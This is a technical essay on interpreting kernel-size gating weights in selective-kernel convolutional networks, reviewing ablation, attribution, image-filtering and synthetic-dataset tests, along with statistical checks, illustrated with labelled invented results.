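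The same calibration might work for kernel-size weights. An experimenter could remove the 5×5 branch from random blocks of a trained SKNet, fit one coefficient per block, and check whether the calibrated weights predict the damage on new images. If they did, the weights would contain usable information, even if their plain average was misleading. The evidence would still come from the removals, however, and the coefficients for some blocks might be zero.

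Other recent results are less favourable. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about a passage, removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the answer's log-odds. They report r², the share of variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to another. Average attention was very similar across five open models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's log-odds changes (median r² of 0.002).

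The 0.002 figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it compares attention in one model with removals in another. Removal effects agreed only moderately between models, at 0.451, but 0.002 is so much lower that differences between models can hardly be the whole explanation. The result also bears on the common argument for gates that several training runs of a network produce similar kernel-size weights. Such weights are reproducible but may still fail to predict the effect of removing a branch.

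The method of averaging also mattered. Chlenski and colleagues found almost no correlation (r² ≤ 0.054) between average attention and attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through successive layers. Anyone who summarises thousands of kernel-size weights in one number similarly has to choose how to combine them.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation in several small language models, by 16% to 24% where they measured it. The change had no effect on two models, did some harm to a third and had mixed effects on a fourth. They confirmed the increase only for words five positions back but looked for effects at distances of 40 to 90, which weakens the test.

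### Masks on tables of data

Some networks for tabular data, such as census records, learn a mask that multiplies each column by a weight. Deshmukh and colleagues, whose EEG gate ranked features almost in reverse order of importance, review the evidence on these masks. TabNet, one such network, recovered the relevant columns on synthetic data, where the experimenters knew the right answer. On the UCI Adult census dataset, learned masks and attention weights agreed poorly with KernelSHAP, which estimates each column's contribution to a prediction.

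The two results are compatible. In synthetic data, some columns usually matter and the others are noise, so a mask that suppresses the noise ranks the columns correctly. Real columns overlap, as education and occupation do, so several masks can work equally well. KernelSHAP is itself an estimate, so the disagreement doesn't prove the masks wrong. Kernel-size branches are more like the real columns, since they all receive the same input.

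Deshmukh and colleagues also point to a more serious problem, which Jethani and colleagues described in 2021. A selector trained together with the part of the network that makes the prediction can encode the answer in the mask. For example, a selector could always keep the top left pixel of a cat photograph and the bottom right pixel of a dog photograph. The predictor could then classify every photograph correctly from the position of the surviving pixel. Someone reading the mask would conclude that a corner pixel identifies cats.

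An input-dependent gate over kernel sizes could do the same. Suppose the 3×3 branch outputs 1 and the 5×5 branch outputs 2 at every position of every image, so that neither carries any information. Then

V = a·1 + (1 − a)·2 = 2 − a

If the gate sets a to 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, V is 1.1 for cats and 1.9 for dogs, and the later layers can tell them apart. Neither branch gives the network any information about the image, even though the weights seem to show a preference for fine detail in cats and coarse structure in dogs. Replacing each branch's output with its average would therefore change nothing. The network's accuracy depends on the gate, and holding the gate constant would destroy it.

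A trained network is unlikely to go that far, but its gate may pass on some information about the image that is unrelated to kernel size. SKNet's gate has access to averages from every channel, and the version with two 3×3 branches gained nearly as much from its gate as the standard version did. A fixed gate can't encode answers, because its weights are the same for every image.

### Computing an attribution for each branch

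The simplest attribution method multiplies each input by how strongly the output responds to it. In a linear layer, this product is the input's weight times its value, which is exactly what the input contributes to the output. *Attention to Detail* (Han, 2026) compares only the weights. Its detectors of AI-generated images combine features of the whole image, shrunk to 224 pixels, with features of full-resolution crops. The final layer's weights on the two sets of features have similar distributions, and Han concludes that both sets are comparably relevant. But the features come from two separate networks and may differ in magnitude, so similar weights don't imply similar contributions.

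Adding the crops raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points over the whole image alone. Han did not train a detector on crops alone, so there is no equivalent figure for how much the whole image adds to the crops. The real images were on average nearly twice as wide as the generated ones, and full-resolution crops could help by revealing that difference.

For a gated layer, let F be the network's score for one class. Gradient times activation gives the 3×3 branch

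A₃ = sum over channels and positions of (∂F/∂V) × a·U₃

and the 5×5 branch the same with b·U₅. Like the contribution ratio, this attribution is immune to the scaling problem. Unlike the ratio, it also discounts channels that the later layers ignore. Serrano and Smith's best ranking, which multiplies each weight by the gradient with respect to it, comes to the same quantity if F is the output and the weights vary independently.

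Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so attributions based on them can be misleading. Suppose that at one position in one channel, the gated outputs are 2 from the 3×3 branch and 1 from the 5×5 branch, and the score is their sum, capped at 2. The sum is 3, so a small change in either branch leaves the score at 2. The gradient and both attributions are therefore zero, although removing both branches would lower the score from 2 to 0.

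Integrated gradients avoid this by raising both outputs together from a baseline, here zero, to their actual values and averaging the gradient along the way. As the sum rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 2/3. Multiplying each output by this average gives attributions of 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 and 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67, which add up to the score of 2.

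The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It adds the branches one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. If v is the score with only the listed branches present, then

φ₃ = ½·[v(3×3) − v(none)] + ½·[v(both) − v(5×5)]

In the example, v(none) = 0, v(3×3) = 2, v(5×5) = 1 and v(both) = 2. The 3×3 branch adds 2 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The 5×5 branch adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is 0.5.

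| Measure | 3×3 branch | 5×5 branch |
|---|---|---|
| Gated output | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in score when the branch is removed alone | 1 | 0 |

All four methods below the gated output are legitimate, but each gives a different answer for the same two branch outputs and ceiling. The gating weights could be almost anything. For example, the 3×3 branch's output of 2 could come from a weight of 0.2 on a value of 10, and the 5×5 branch's output of 1 from a weight of 0.8 on a value of 1.25.

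Computing Shapley values for three branches requires the score for each of eight combinations. SKNet-50 has 32 branches across its 16 blocks, which gives more than four billion combinations, so an experimenter would have to sample them. The result would also depend on how and where the experimenter removes a branch, as in any ablation of SKNet.

These comparisons don't help when both branches compute the same map. If the score is also linear, every method in the table gives only the ratio of the gating weights, as the contribution ratio does.

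### Why attributions can't settle the question

If gating weights and attributions disagree, the attributions may be wrong. Jain and Wallace say they don't treat gradients as the ground truth, and attribution methods don't always pass the several checks that researchers have developed.

A randomisation check replaces a network's trained parameters with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a study of EEG networks in which saliency, a method based on plain gradients, failed this check, while another method, DeepLIFT, passed.

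Gating weights do badly on one version of this check. SKNet computes the weights in each block from the image and the layers up to that block, so randomising all the later layers would ruin the network's answers but leave those weights unchanged. The same is true of contribution ratios. An explanation of an answer should change when the answer becomes nonsense, and attributions that use the gradient of the output can. The gating weights could still be informative, because training links them to the later layers.

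ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the best-known retraining benchmark, tests an attribution method's ranking of pixels. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining keeps accuracy from falling merely because the deleted patches are unfamiliar to the network. But it also changes what the benchmark measures, as it does when an experimenter removes a branch and retrains. If a zebra's stripes and its outline are each enough to recognise it, the new network can learn to use the outline, and a ranking that correctly identified the stripes would get a poor score.

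*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the altered states also occurred during the model's training. Ordinary tests that switch off a branch of SKNet fail the second condition. A designer could satisfy this condition by switching off branches at random during training, though the resulting network might rely on its branches differently.

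*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some tests keep more or less of the input depending on the attribution, so a method can score better merely because more information survived. The same could happen with branches. If one ranking selects branches that supply 60% of a network's gated output and another selects branches that supply 20%, switching off the first set will probably do more damage, whether or not the first ranking is better.

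### Filtering the image

Changing the image avoids having to divide credit among branches. Most research that uses this approach has studied shape and texture, which differ partly in scale.

Geirhos and colleagues claimed in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

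Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without relying on it in ordinary images.

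They suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 images in 16 categories and tested twenty people on the same images. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into nine patches and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 patches. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

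| | Nine patches shuffled | 36 patches shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

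The networks depend most on local shape, and the patches give a rough size for it in pixels. In a 224-pixel image, each of the nine patches is about 75 pixels wide, and each of the 36 is about 37. The basic ResNet-50 does fairly well when structure up to 75 pixels wide stays intact, but fails on most images when only structure up to 37 pixels wide does. The smaller patches still contain all the fine texture, so texture alone is evidently not enough for this network.

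Some of the lost accuracy may come from the artificial edges that shuffling creates, since 36 patches have two and a half times the total length of cuts that nine patches have. Smoothing also removed less of its target. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, with nearly the same filter settings, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 patches left 18% of the shape. Networks might lose more accuracy if a filter could remove texture as thoroughly as shuffling removes shape. Most of the images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, and such easy images may contain several cues that are each enough to classify them. The results are good evidence that the networks don't rely on texture alone, but they don't establish how much texture contributes.

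Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of images. Compared with networks for everyday photographs, those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite photographs depended more on texture and less on local shape. The aerial result fits poorly with the usual interpretation of LSKNet, which emphasises the wide surroundings of objects in aerial photographs. However, Burgert and colleagues classified whole scenes, while LSKNet locates objects, and recognising a bridge may require more context than recognising a wheat field.

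### Frequency bands and kernel sizes

Shape and texture are only loosely tied to size, because a zebra's stripes can be wider than a bird's whole outline. Spatial frequency is a more exact measure. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a period in pixels, and a filter can remove the waves in a chosen range of periods. A Gaussian blur removes mainly the short ones. If σ is the blur's standard deviation and p the period, the share of a wave's contrast that remains is

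e^(−2π²σ²/p²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels preserves less than 1% of the amplitude of a sinusoidal pattern with a period of 4 pixels, 29% for a period of 8, 73% for 16 and 93% for 32. If a network's accuracy collapses under this blur, the network relies on structure with periods below about 16 pixels, whatever the size of its kernels.

Adding noise to a frequency band, like removing the band, can test whether a network relies on it. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian and colleagues added noise in one frequency band at a time. People needed a band about one octave wide to recognise objects, so the longest period in the band was twice the shortest. Networks needed a band two to four times as wide, so the longest period was four to sixteen times the shortest. In an SKNet block, the window of the nominal 5×5 branch is less than twice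 as wide as that of the 3×3 branch. A network could easily rely on a range of scales wider than the difference between its two branches, and "fine or coarse" would then describe it poorly.

Designers can also give the branches known scales from the start. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) begin with a texture classifier whose parameters exactly implement a cascade of wavelets (filters that each respond to one scale and orientation). They then limit how far training can move the parameters, a limit that ordinary kernel-size branches lack. Without such a limit, they warn, trained parameters may lose any clear relation to the algorithm that inspired the architecture.

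None of the twelve networks in Burgert and colleagues' comparison has a gate over kernel sizes, and the SKNet and LSKNet papers report no accuracy on filtered images, so SKNet's and LSKNet's weights can't be compared with a measured reliance on image scale. Burgert and colleagues' results do allow a comparison with kernel size itself. The two ResNet-50s have identical kernels, mostly 3×3 and 1×1, but modern training raised the accuracy retained after shuffling 36 patches from 28% to 62%. ConvNeXt uses 7×7 kernels, and its results are within about four points of the modern ResNet-50's in every column. In these networks, training affected reliance on local structure far more than kernel size did.

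## Tests to run before reading the weights as an explanation

A researcher who wants to use kernel-size weights as an explanation can check them by running the quickest tests first. Most of the tests need only the finished network and its validation images. The others require training new networks, which may take minutes or weeks.

### Stating the claim

"The network prefers coarse features" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the part of the network, the images and the change that should do damage. Here is one for each sense of reliance:

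- Replacing the 5×5 branch in this trained network lowers accuracy more than replacing the 3×3 branch.
- A new network trained without 5×5 kernels is less accurate.
- Removing structure wider than 16 pixels from the images changes this network's answers.

The weight and the damage from removal must also refer to the same unit. In their EEG experiment, Deshmukh and colleagues used one weight per feature for all five electrodes because their removal test took the feature away from all five at once. Likewise, a weight from one SKNet block should be compared with the damage from removing the branch from that block, not from the whole network.

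| Test | Cost | Claim it can support | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution ratios | One pass over the validation images | Branches with larger weights supply more of the layer's output | A heavily weighted branch supplies little |
| Equal gates | One pass | The trained network needs its learned weights | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Removing one branch | Three passes per branch | The trained network relies more on branches with larger weights | A lightly weighted branch does more damage |
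| Removing two branches | A few passes per pair | The network can do without a branch whose removal does little damage | Removing it along with another does far more damage than the two separate removals combined |
| Attribution | Passes forwards and backwards | An independent estimate ranks the branches as the weights do | The rankings differ, and the attribution predicts removal damage better |
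| Filtering the image | A few passes per filter and branch | The branch carries structure of the stated size | Its effect stays the same without that structure |
| New seeds | Several training runs | The pattern in the weights recurs in networks of this design | The order changes from run to run |
| Retraining without a branch | One training run per branch and seed | The task needs the branch | The new network is just as accurate |
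| Planted scale | A new dataset and several training runs | The weights follow the image scale that matters | The weights stay put when that scale changes |

### Tests on the finished network

In an invented example, a network with 80% accuracy has a gated layer with three branches. The weights, averaged over the validation images, are 0.2 for the 3×3 branch, 0.3 for the 5×5 and 0.5 for the 7×7. Readers usually take such weights to mean that the layer relies mainly on its 7×7 kernel.

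| Branch (invented results) | Weight | Average size before the gate | Contribution ratio | Points lost with the mean | Points lost with zero | Points lost with another image's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 55% | 6.0 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 5×5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 27% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 7×7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The contribution ratios reverse the ranking by weight. The 3×3 branch has the smallest weight but supplies more than half of the gated output, because its values are much larger before the gate. A researcher should report both the weights and the ratios, as Deshmukh and colleagues did for their features. In their experiment, taking size into account made the scores agree less with the effects of removing features, so the ratio can't replace the later tests.

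Next, the researcher sets all three weights to one third. If accuracy stays at 80%, the differences between the weights don't explain the network's performance. If accuracy falls, the network needs its learned weights, but, as with dynamic convolution, this doesn't show which branch matters most. For an input-dependent gate, the researcher can also try fixing each branch's weight at its average across inputs.

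#### Zero, mean and another image's value

The researcher removes a branch by replacing its gated output while leaving the other branches and all the weights unchanged. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many images, and resample ablation with its value on a randomly chosen image. None of these replacements depends on the current image, but they can reduce the network's performance by very different amounts.

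*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value that need not be neutral for a network's components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because more of the model had to be kept to maintain good performance.

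Convolutional networks can behave the opposite way. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. A likely reason is that the ReLU makes zero a common value, while a map that equals its mean everywhere may be rare. SKNet's branches also end in a ReLU, so the mean may not be the less damaging replacement for them either. Reporting results for all three replacements avoids having to guess which does the least damage.

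The choice of replacement value can also change the ranking. Li and Janson compared several replacements in GPT-2 against counterfactual ablation, a more careful method that takes a component's value from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for another input's value and 0.907 for the constant that does the least damage. They find that constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean, which takes more computation than a single pass but much less than training a network.

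Li and Janson also measure damage against the original model's own predictions instead of the correct labels. This is useful alongside accuracy because if removing a branch corrects 300 answers and makes 300 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the network used the branch.

In the invented network, all three replacements give the same order, which is the reverse of the order by weight. This contradicts the claim that the network relies most on its 7×7 branch, at least when branches are tested one at a time.

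#### Pairs of branches

A branch can do little damage when removed because another branch supplies the same information. Removing both at once exposes this. Fatan Serj and colleagues give a simple measure, which compares the separate losses with the joint one:

interaction = (loss without A + loss without B) − loss without both

If A and B can substitute for each other, the loss from removing both exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each alone, and the interaction is negative. If each is useful only when the other is present, removing one already disables the other, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum and the interaction is positive.

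Fatan Serj and colleagues found positive interactions in all five pairs of components they report. Removing a learning rule that keeps units from duplicating each other lowered performance by 5.5 points, and removing a memory module lowered it by 3.2. Removing both lowered it by 7.0 points rather than the 8.7 expected from adding the separate drops, which gives an interaction of 1.7. They call these results exploratory because they did not correct for testing several pairs.

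The invented network behaves differently.

| Branches removed (invented results) | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 and 5×5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | −0.2 |
| 3×3 and 7×7 | 6.5 | 6.6 | −0.1 |
| 5×5 and 7×7 | 3.0 | 11.0 | −8.0 |

The two larger kernels can evidently substitute for each other. Removing only the 7×7 branch lowers the score by just 0.5 points while the 5×5 remains, so the small loss doesn't show that the network ignores what the 7×7 branch detects. Removing both larger kernels lowers the score by 11.0 points, compared with 6.0 for the 3×3, so together they matter more. The weights ranked the single branches backwards, but their combined 0.8 on the larger kernels fits this result, which single removals alone would have missed.

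Part of the 11.0 points could arise because replacing two of the three branches gives the later layers inputs less like those they were trained on. Using the least damaging constants as replacements reduces this problem. Accuracy also can't fall much below chance, so in a fragile network the loss from replacing both branches together may be understated.

#### Attribution and filtered images

Gradient times activation needs one backward pass per image, so it can cover every block with little compute. Agreement between its scores and the weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gating weight is one of the factors in the attribution. Even if the gradients were pure noise, branches with larger weights would tend to get larger scores. The researcher should check that the attribution predicts the removal losses in a few blocks before using it for the rest.

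None of these tests involves image scale. To test scale, the researcher can filter coarse structure or fine detail out of the validation images and repeat the removals. If the larger kernels carry coarse structure, removing them should reduce accuracy less on images that have lost their coarse structure, and about as much as on unfiltered images when only fine detail is lost. But filtering lowers accuracy by itself. Some of the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested kept less than 30% of their accuracy on heavily shuffled images, which leaves little room to measure a further drop from removing a branch.

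Li and Janson's counterfactual ablation suggests a way around this. They note that matched inputs are hard to construct for many language tasks. For images, a filter can produce one from any photograph. The researcher runs the network on the original image and on a filtered copy, then inserts the larger branches' outputs from the copy into the run on the original, while the 3×3 branch still receives the original image.

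Suppose the invented network's score drops by 0.8 points when the 5×5 and 7×7 outputs are computed from a copy of the input without fine detail, and by 9.6 points when they are computed from a copy without coarse structure. This would be good evidence that the larger kernels carry coarse structure. The reverse result would refute that claim, however large the kernels' weights were, because it would mean that these kernels mainly detect texture.

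### Tests that need new networks

Training the same design again with new seeds shows whether the pattern in the weights recurs. Some of the runs should start from different gating weights, as in a comparison between datasets, because a new seed usually leaves those weights unchanged. Fatan Serj and colleagues warn that their narrow confidence intervals, typically about half a point either way, cover only variation in the initial parameters and the order of the images, not changes in the training settings.

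Retraining the network without a branch tests whether the task needs that branch. The new network should have about as many parameters as the old one, or the comparison will confuse the benefit of a kernel size with the benefit of extra capacity. Fatan Serj and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their tests, where removing the memory module also removes about 115,000 of 1.2 million parameters. Replacing the branch with a second 3×3 branch, as in the SKNet experiments, is a better control than removing it.

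The computing time for these tests varies widely. Deshmukh and colleagues trained 90 networks, covering seven removals and three kinds of gating with nine seeds each, in about five hours on a laptop's graphics processor. Fatan Serj and colleagues' system takes about 26 hours per seed on a data-centre processor, so 14 seeds of a single version take about 364 hours. A researcher with a large image network may have to run these tests on a smaller version, and the result might not apply to the full network.

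### The statistics of ranking a few branches

Three branches can be ordered in six ways. Spearman's rank correlation between their order by weight and their order by damage can therefore take only four values: 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, 0.5 for two of the remaining orders, and −0.5 for the other two. The perfect disagreement in the invented network would arise by chance one time in six, as would perfect agreement.

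The researcher therefore has to pool many layers, but layers of the same network aren't independent, because they were trained together. It is safer to average the correlations over each network's layers and treat each network as one observation.

Deshmukh and colleagues used an exact sign-flip test for this last step. If weight and damage were unrelated, each network's average would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test keeps the size of each average, tries every combination of signs, and counts how many give an overall average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

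Suppose six networks give invented averages of −0.41, −0.35, −0.30, −0.28, −0.22 and +0.06. Their mean is −0.25. Six values have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, and four of these give a mean at least that far from zero: the observed signs, the same signs with the last one negative, and both of these with every sign flipped. The p-value is 4/64, or 0.06. If all six averages had been negative, the p-value would have been 2/64, or 0.03.

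The number of networks limits how small the p-value can get. With five networks, the minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the result can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all five agree. With nine, the minimum is 2/512, or 0.0039. Deshmukh and colleagues advise reading a result at this minimum as "all seeds agreed", not as evidence that the true p-value is very small.

More seeds don't entirely remove the one-in-six problem. A design may give its 7×7 branch the largest weight in every run for one reason, such as small outputs, and lose the most accuracy without its 3×3 branch in every run for another. The order by weight would then be the opposite of the order by accuracy loss in all nine networks, with a p-value of 0.0039, though a single coincidence could have produced all nine results. Because the disagreement is reproducible, it is enough to reject the weights as a ranking in this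 design, but not to conclude that kernel-size weights are misleading in general. A result in the weights' favour would also apply only to the design tested.

The same data can also be compared across layers. SKNet-50 has 16 blocks, so a researcher can test whether the 5×5 branch accounts for a larger share of the damage in blocks where it has a larger weight. Sixteen pairs of values allow a much finer comparison than a ranking of two or three branches. Using shares instead of raw losses keeps blocks that matter a lot overall from dominating the result.

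Ranks also discard the size of the differences. Losses of 6.0, 2.5 and 0.5 points give the same ranks as losses of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, so the losses themselves belong in the report.

### Planting a known scale

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows which scale a network ought to use. A synthetic dataset can avoid this problem by making the labels depend on structure of one known size. If the weights stay the same when that size changes, they can't be a reliable guide to image scale in photographs.

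Navon figures are well suited to testing which image scales a network relies on, because each is a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. The psychologist David Navon introduced them in the 1970s to study how people process wholes and parts. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, generated 3,250 of them from every pair of different letters in five positions. They trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. Both designs they tried, AlexNet and ResNet-50, learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones.

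The images are the same in both tasks and only the labels differ, so if a gated network puts more weight on its large kernels when trained to classify the large letter, the cause can't be colour, resolution or the number of images. Hermann and colleagues used networks without kernel-size gates, so this comparison would be a new use of their dataset. *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives some evidence that such figures can separate the two scales. In that study, a network stream designed to detect global form classified 86.28% of the figures correctly by the large shape and 56.42% by the small one.

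*Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) plants cues more directly, by altering one class in a set of 10,000 face photographs. It darkens rows of pixels by 10% in a regular pattern as a fine cue, and adds a white square of 15×15 pixels, meant as a coarse cue. A test of a gate would need the two cues in separate datasets, because a network that sees both can use either. The square is also less coarse than it looks, because a 3×3 kernel can detect its sharp edges.

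Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) avoided sharp edges in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* by building images directly from wave patterns. They divided the possible frequencies into four bands and generated four datasets, each with a class that contained only one band. ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four datasets, whether its band was the coarsest or the finest. So if a gate always favours small kernels, the explanation can't be that networks can only learn fine detail.

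In their experiments, one class contained all four bands, but in two of the datasets, removing two bands from the test images changed the network's recognition rate for that class by only about one percentage point. The network had learned a shortcut and ignored much of what the experimenters had planted. So before comparing the weights with the planted scale, the researcher should filter the test images to check that the network uses that scale.

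The planted scale must also make kernel size affect accuracy, or nothing in training will push the gate towards one size. Pintea and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits at their original size and enlarged four times. In a two-layer network, replacing 3×3 kernels with 9×9 ones raised accuracy from 97.0% to 98.9% on the original digits and from 86.3% to 95.8% on the enlarged ones. A gate over those two sizes should therefore shift towards 9×9 on the enlarged digits. With four layers, 5×5 kernels did as well as 9×9 ones or better, since depth also widens the receptive field, so it is best to start with a shallow network.

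Passing this test would show that the weights can follow image scale in a simple case. Photographs contain many overlapping cues, so the weights could still be misleading there, and a researcher would also need to run the filtering test.

### Designs that make the weights easier to trust

Some design choices remove causes of error before training begins. Normalising each branch's output immediately before the gate, without a learned scale or shift, solves the scaling problem and takes little extra computation, but it doesn't address overlap between branches. The weights can still mislead after normalisation. *DARTS* normalises in this way during its search, yet *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* found that operations with larger weights were often worse, and the EEG gate misranked features that Deshmukh and colleagues had already standardised.

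#### Sparse and hard selection

If a gate gives a branch a weight of exactly zero, that branch adds nothing to the sum. *The Explanation Game* (2020) applies this idea to attention over words and describes hard attention as the extreme case. Hard attention passes on only the selected inputs, so it is sometimes said to be faithful by construction. Hard selection is difficult to train, however, because choosing one option outright has no useful gradient.

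Sparsemax is a compromise that works with ordinary training. With two branches, it calculates the first branch's weight by subtracting the second score from the first, adding 1, halving the result, and limiting it to the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, where a softmax would give 0.69 and 0.31. If the scores differ by 1 or more, the lower-scoring branch gets a weight of exactly zero.

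A weight of zero shows only that a branch contributed nothing directly to this layer's output for this image. In a block like SKNet's, that branch can still affect the output indirectly, because every branch helps to set the weights. Zero weights on some branches don't make the ranking of the others any more reliable.

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) tested whether sparsity makes attention easier to interpret in text classifiers and found little benefit. Sparse weights could pick out influential internal vectors, but the study found no plausible way to trace these vectors back to a small set of influential words. It concluded that sparsity may make attention a worse explanation, though it notes that Treviso and Martins (2020) had found sparsity helpful. Likewise, knowing for certain that the 5×5 branch was active doesn't show what in the image it responded to.

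Sparsity has other drawbacks. In architecture search, weights tend to converge to the same value, which leaves the final choice to noise. *BATS* (2020), a method for designing networks with binary values, lowers the softmax temperature to make the weights more uneven. In dynamic convolution, though, a low temperature from the start reduced accuracy by 4.6 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, lists instability and difficulty of scaling as problems with training networks whose parameters are mostly zero. It is more positive about sparse attention and describes SPARTAN, a model whose training objective keeps performance at the level of a dense version.

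#### Branches with a fixed scale

The most promising designs restrict what each branch can detect. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that blurs its input by different amounts and uses Gaussian derivatives to separate out the high frequencies. Its accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary networks. Pintea and colleagues applied a similar restriction to DeepLabv2, a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. They replaced four parallel convolutions with Gaussian-derivative filters that share the same pattern and differ only in size. The score fell from 76.13 to 75.17, which seems a small loss for isolating scale, and the layer used less than a third of the parameters.

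Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, run copies of a whole network in parallel. The copies, called scale channels, share all their learned parameters but use filters of different sizes, and the network pools their class scores at the end. With max pooling, each class's score comes only from the highest-scoring channel, so there are no learned weights over scales to misread and no later layers that could undo the choice.

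Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained these networks on CIFAR-10 images at one size and tested them on images from half to twice that size. Over five runs, the selected filter size rose in proportion to the image size. The trend was sharp with max pooling and a smooth approximation to it, but more spread out with average pooling, which lets every channel contribute. *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020) reports much the same pattern for an earlier network of this kind on handwritten digits, for each of three training sizes.

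This is the best evidence that a learned network can correctly indicate a change in image scale, but the proportionality follows from the design. Perzanowski and Lindeberg prove that enlarging an image shifts its response to a channel with larger filters. The experiment confirms that the real network behaves this way, but not that the selected filters match the size of the structure that identifies the object. According to *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021), nothing guarantees that the learned features peak at the relevant scale, though training should encourage it.

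Processing the whole image in every channel takes several times the computation. Changes that improve the network can also make the selected scales harder to interpret. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give slightly less certain answers, made these networks better at handling new sizes but made the selected scales less distinct.

In their earlier networks, Perzanowski and Lindeberg randomly switched off 20% or 30% of the scale channels' outputs during training so that the network wouldn't depend too heavily on any one scale. The same technique would also suit ordinary gates. Removing a branch later would then be a fairer test, but the network may spread information more evenly over its branches than it would have without this training.

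### What a quick look at the weights is good for

Plotting the weights takes little effort and can reveal a gate that has failed to train. In an input-dependent gate, weights that are the same for every image suggest that the gate is not using its input. Weights that stay at their starting values may mean that the gate receives too little gradient. A weight very close to 1 is also a warning sign, because training can barely change it even if the other branch would be useful. The derivative of a two-branch softmax weight a with respect to its score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999.

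None of these signs proves that something is wrong, because the task may need only a constant mixture. Weights that vary don't prove that the network uses what they select, either. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) describes attempts to feed extra signals into vision-language models whose own parameters stay fixed. In one version, the learned gate shrank to 0.005, which almost erased the signal, but the positions that held it still drew 24.0% of the attention from the answer, 36.7 times the share expected by chance. The paper concludes that attention to such positions can't indicate use, "in either direction".

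Hospital staff can also monitor the weights of a network already in service to detect changes in its images. If a gate's average 5×5 weight moves from 0.45 to 0.60 after the hospital replaces its scanner, the images have changed in some way that affects the network. The shift is a reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't show whether the change is in scale, contrast or noise.

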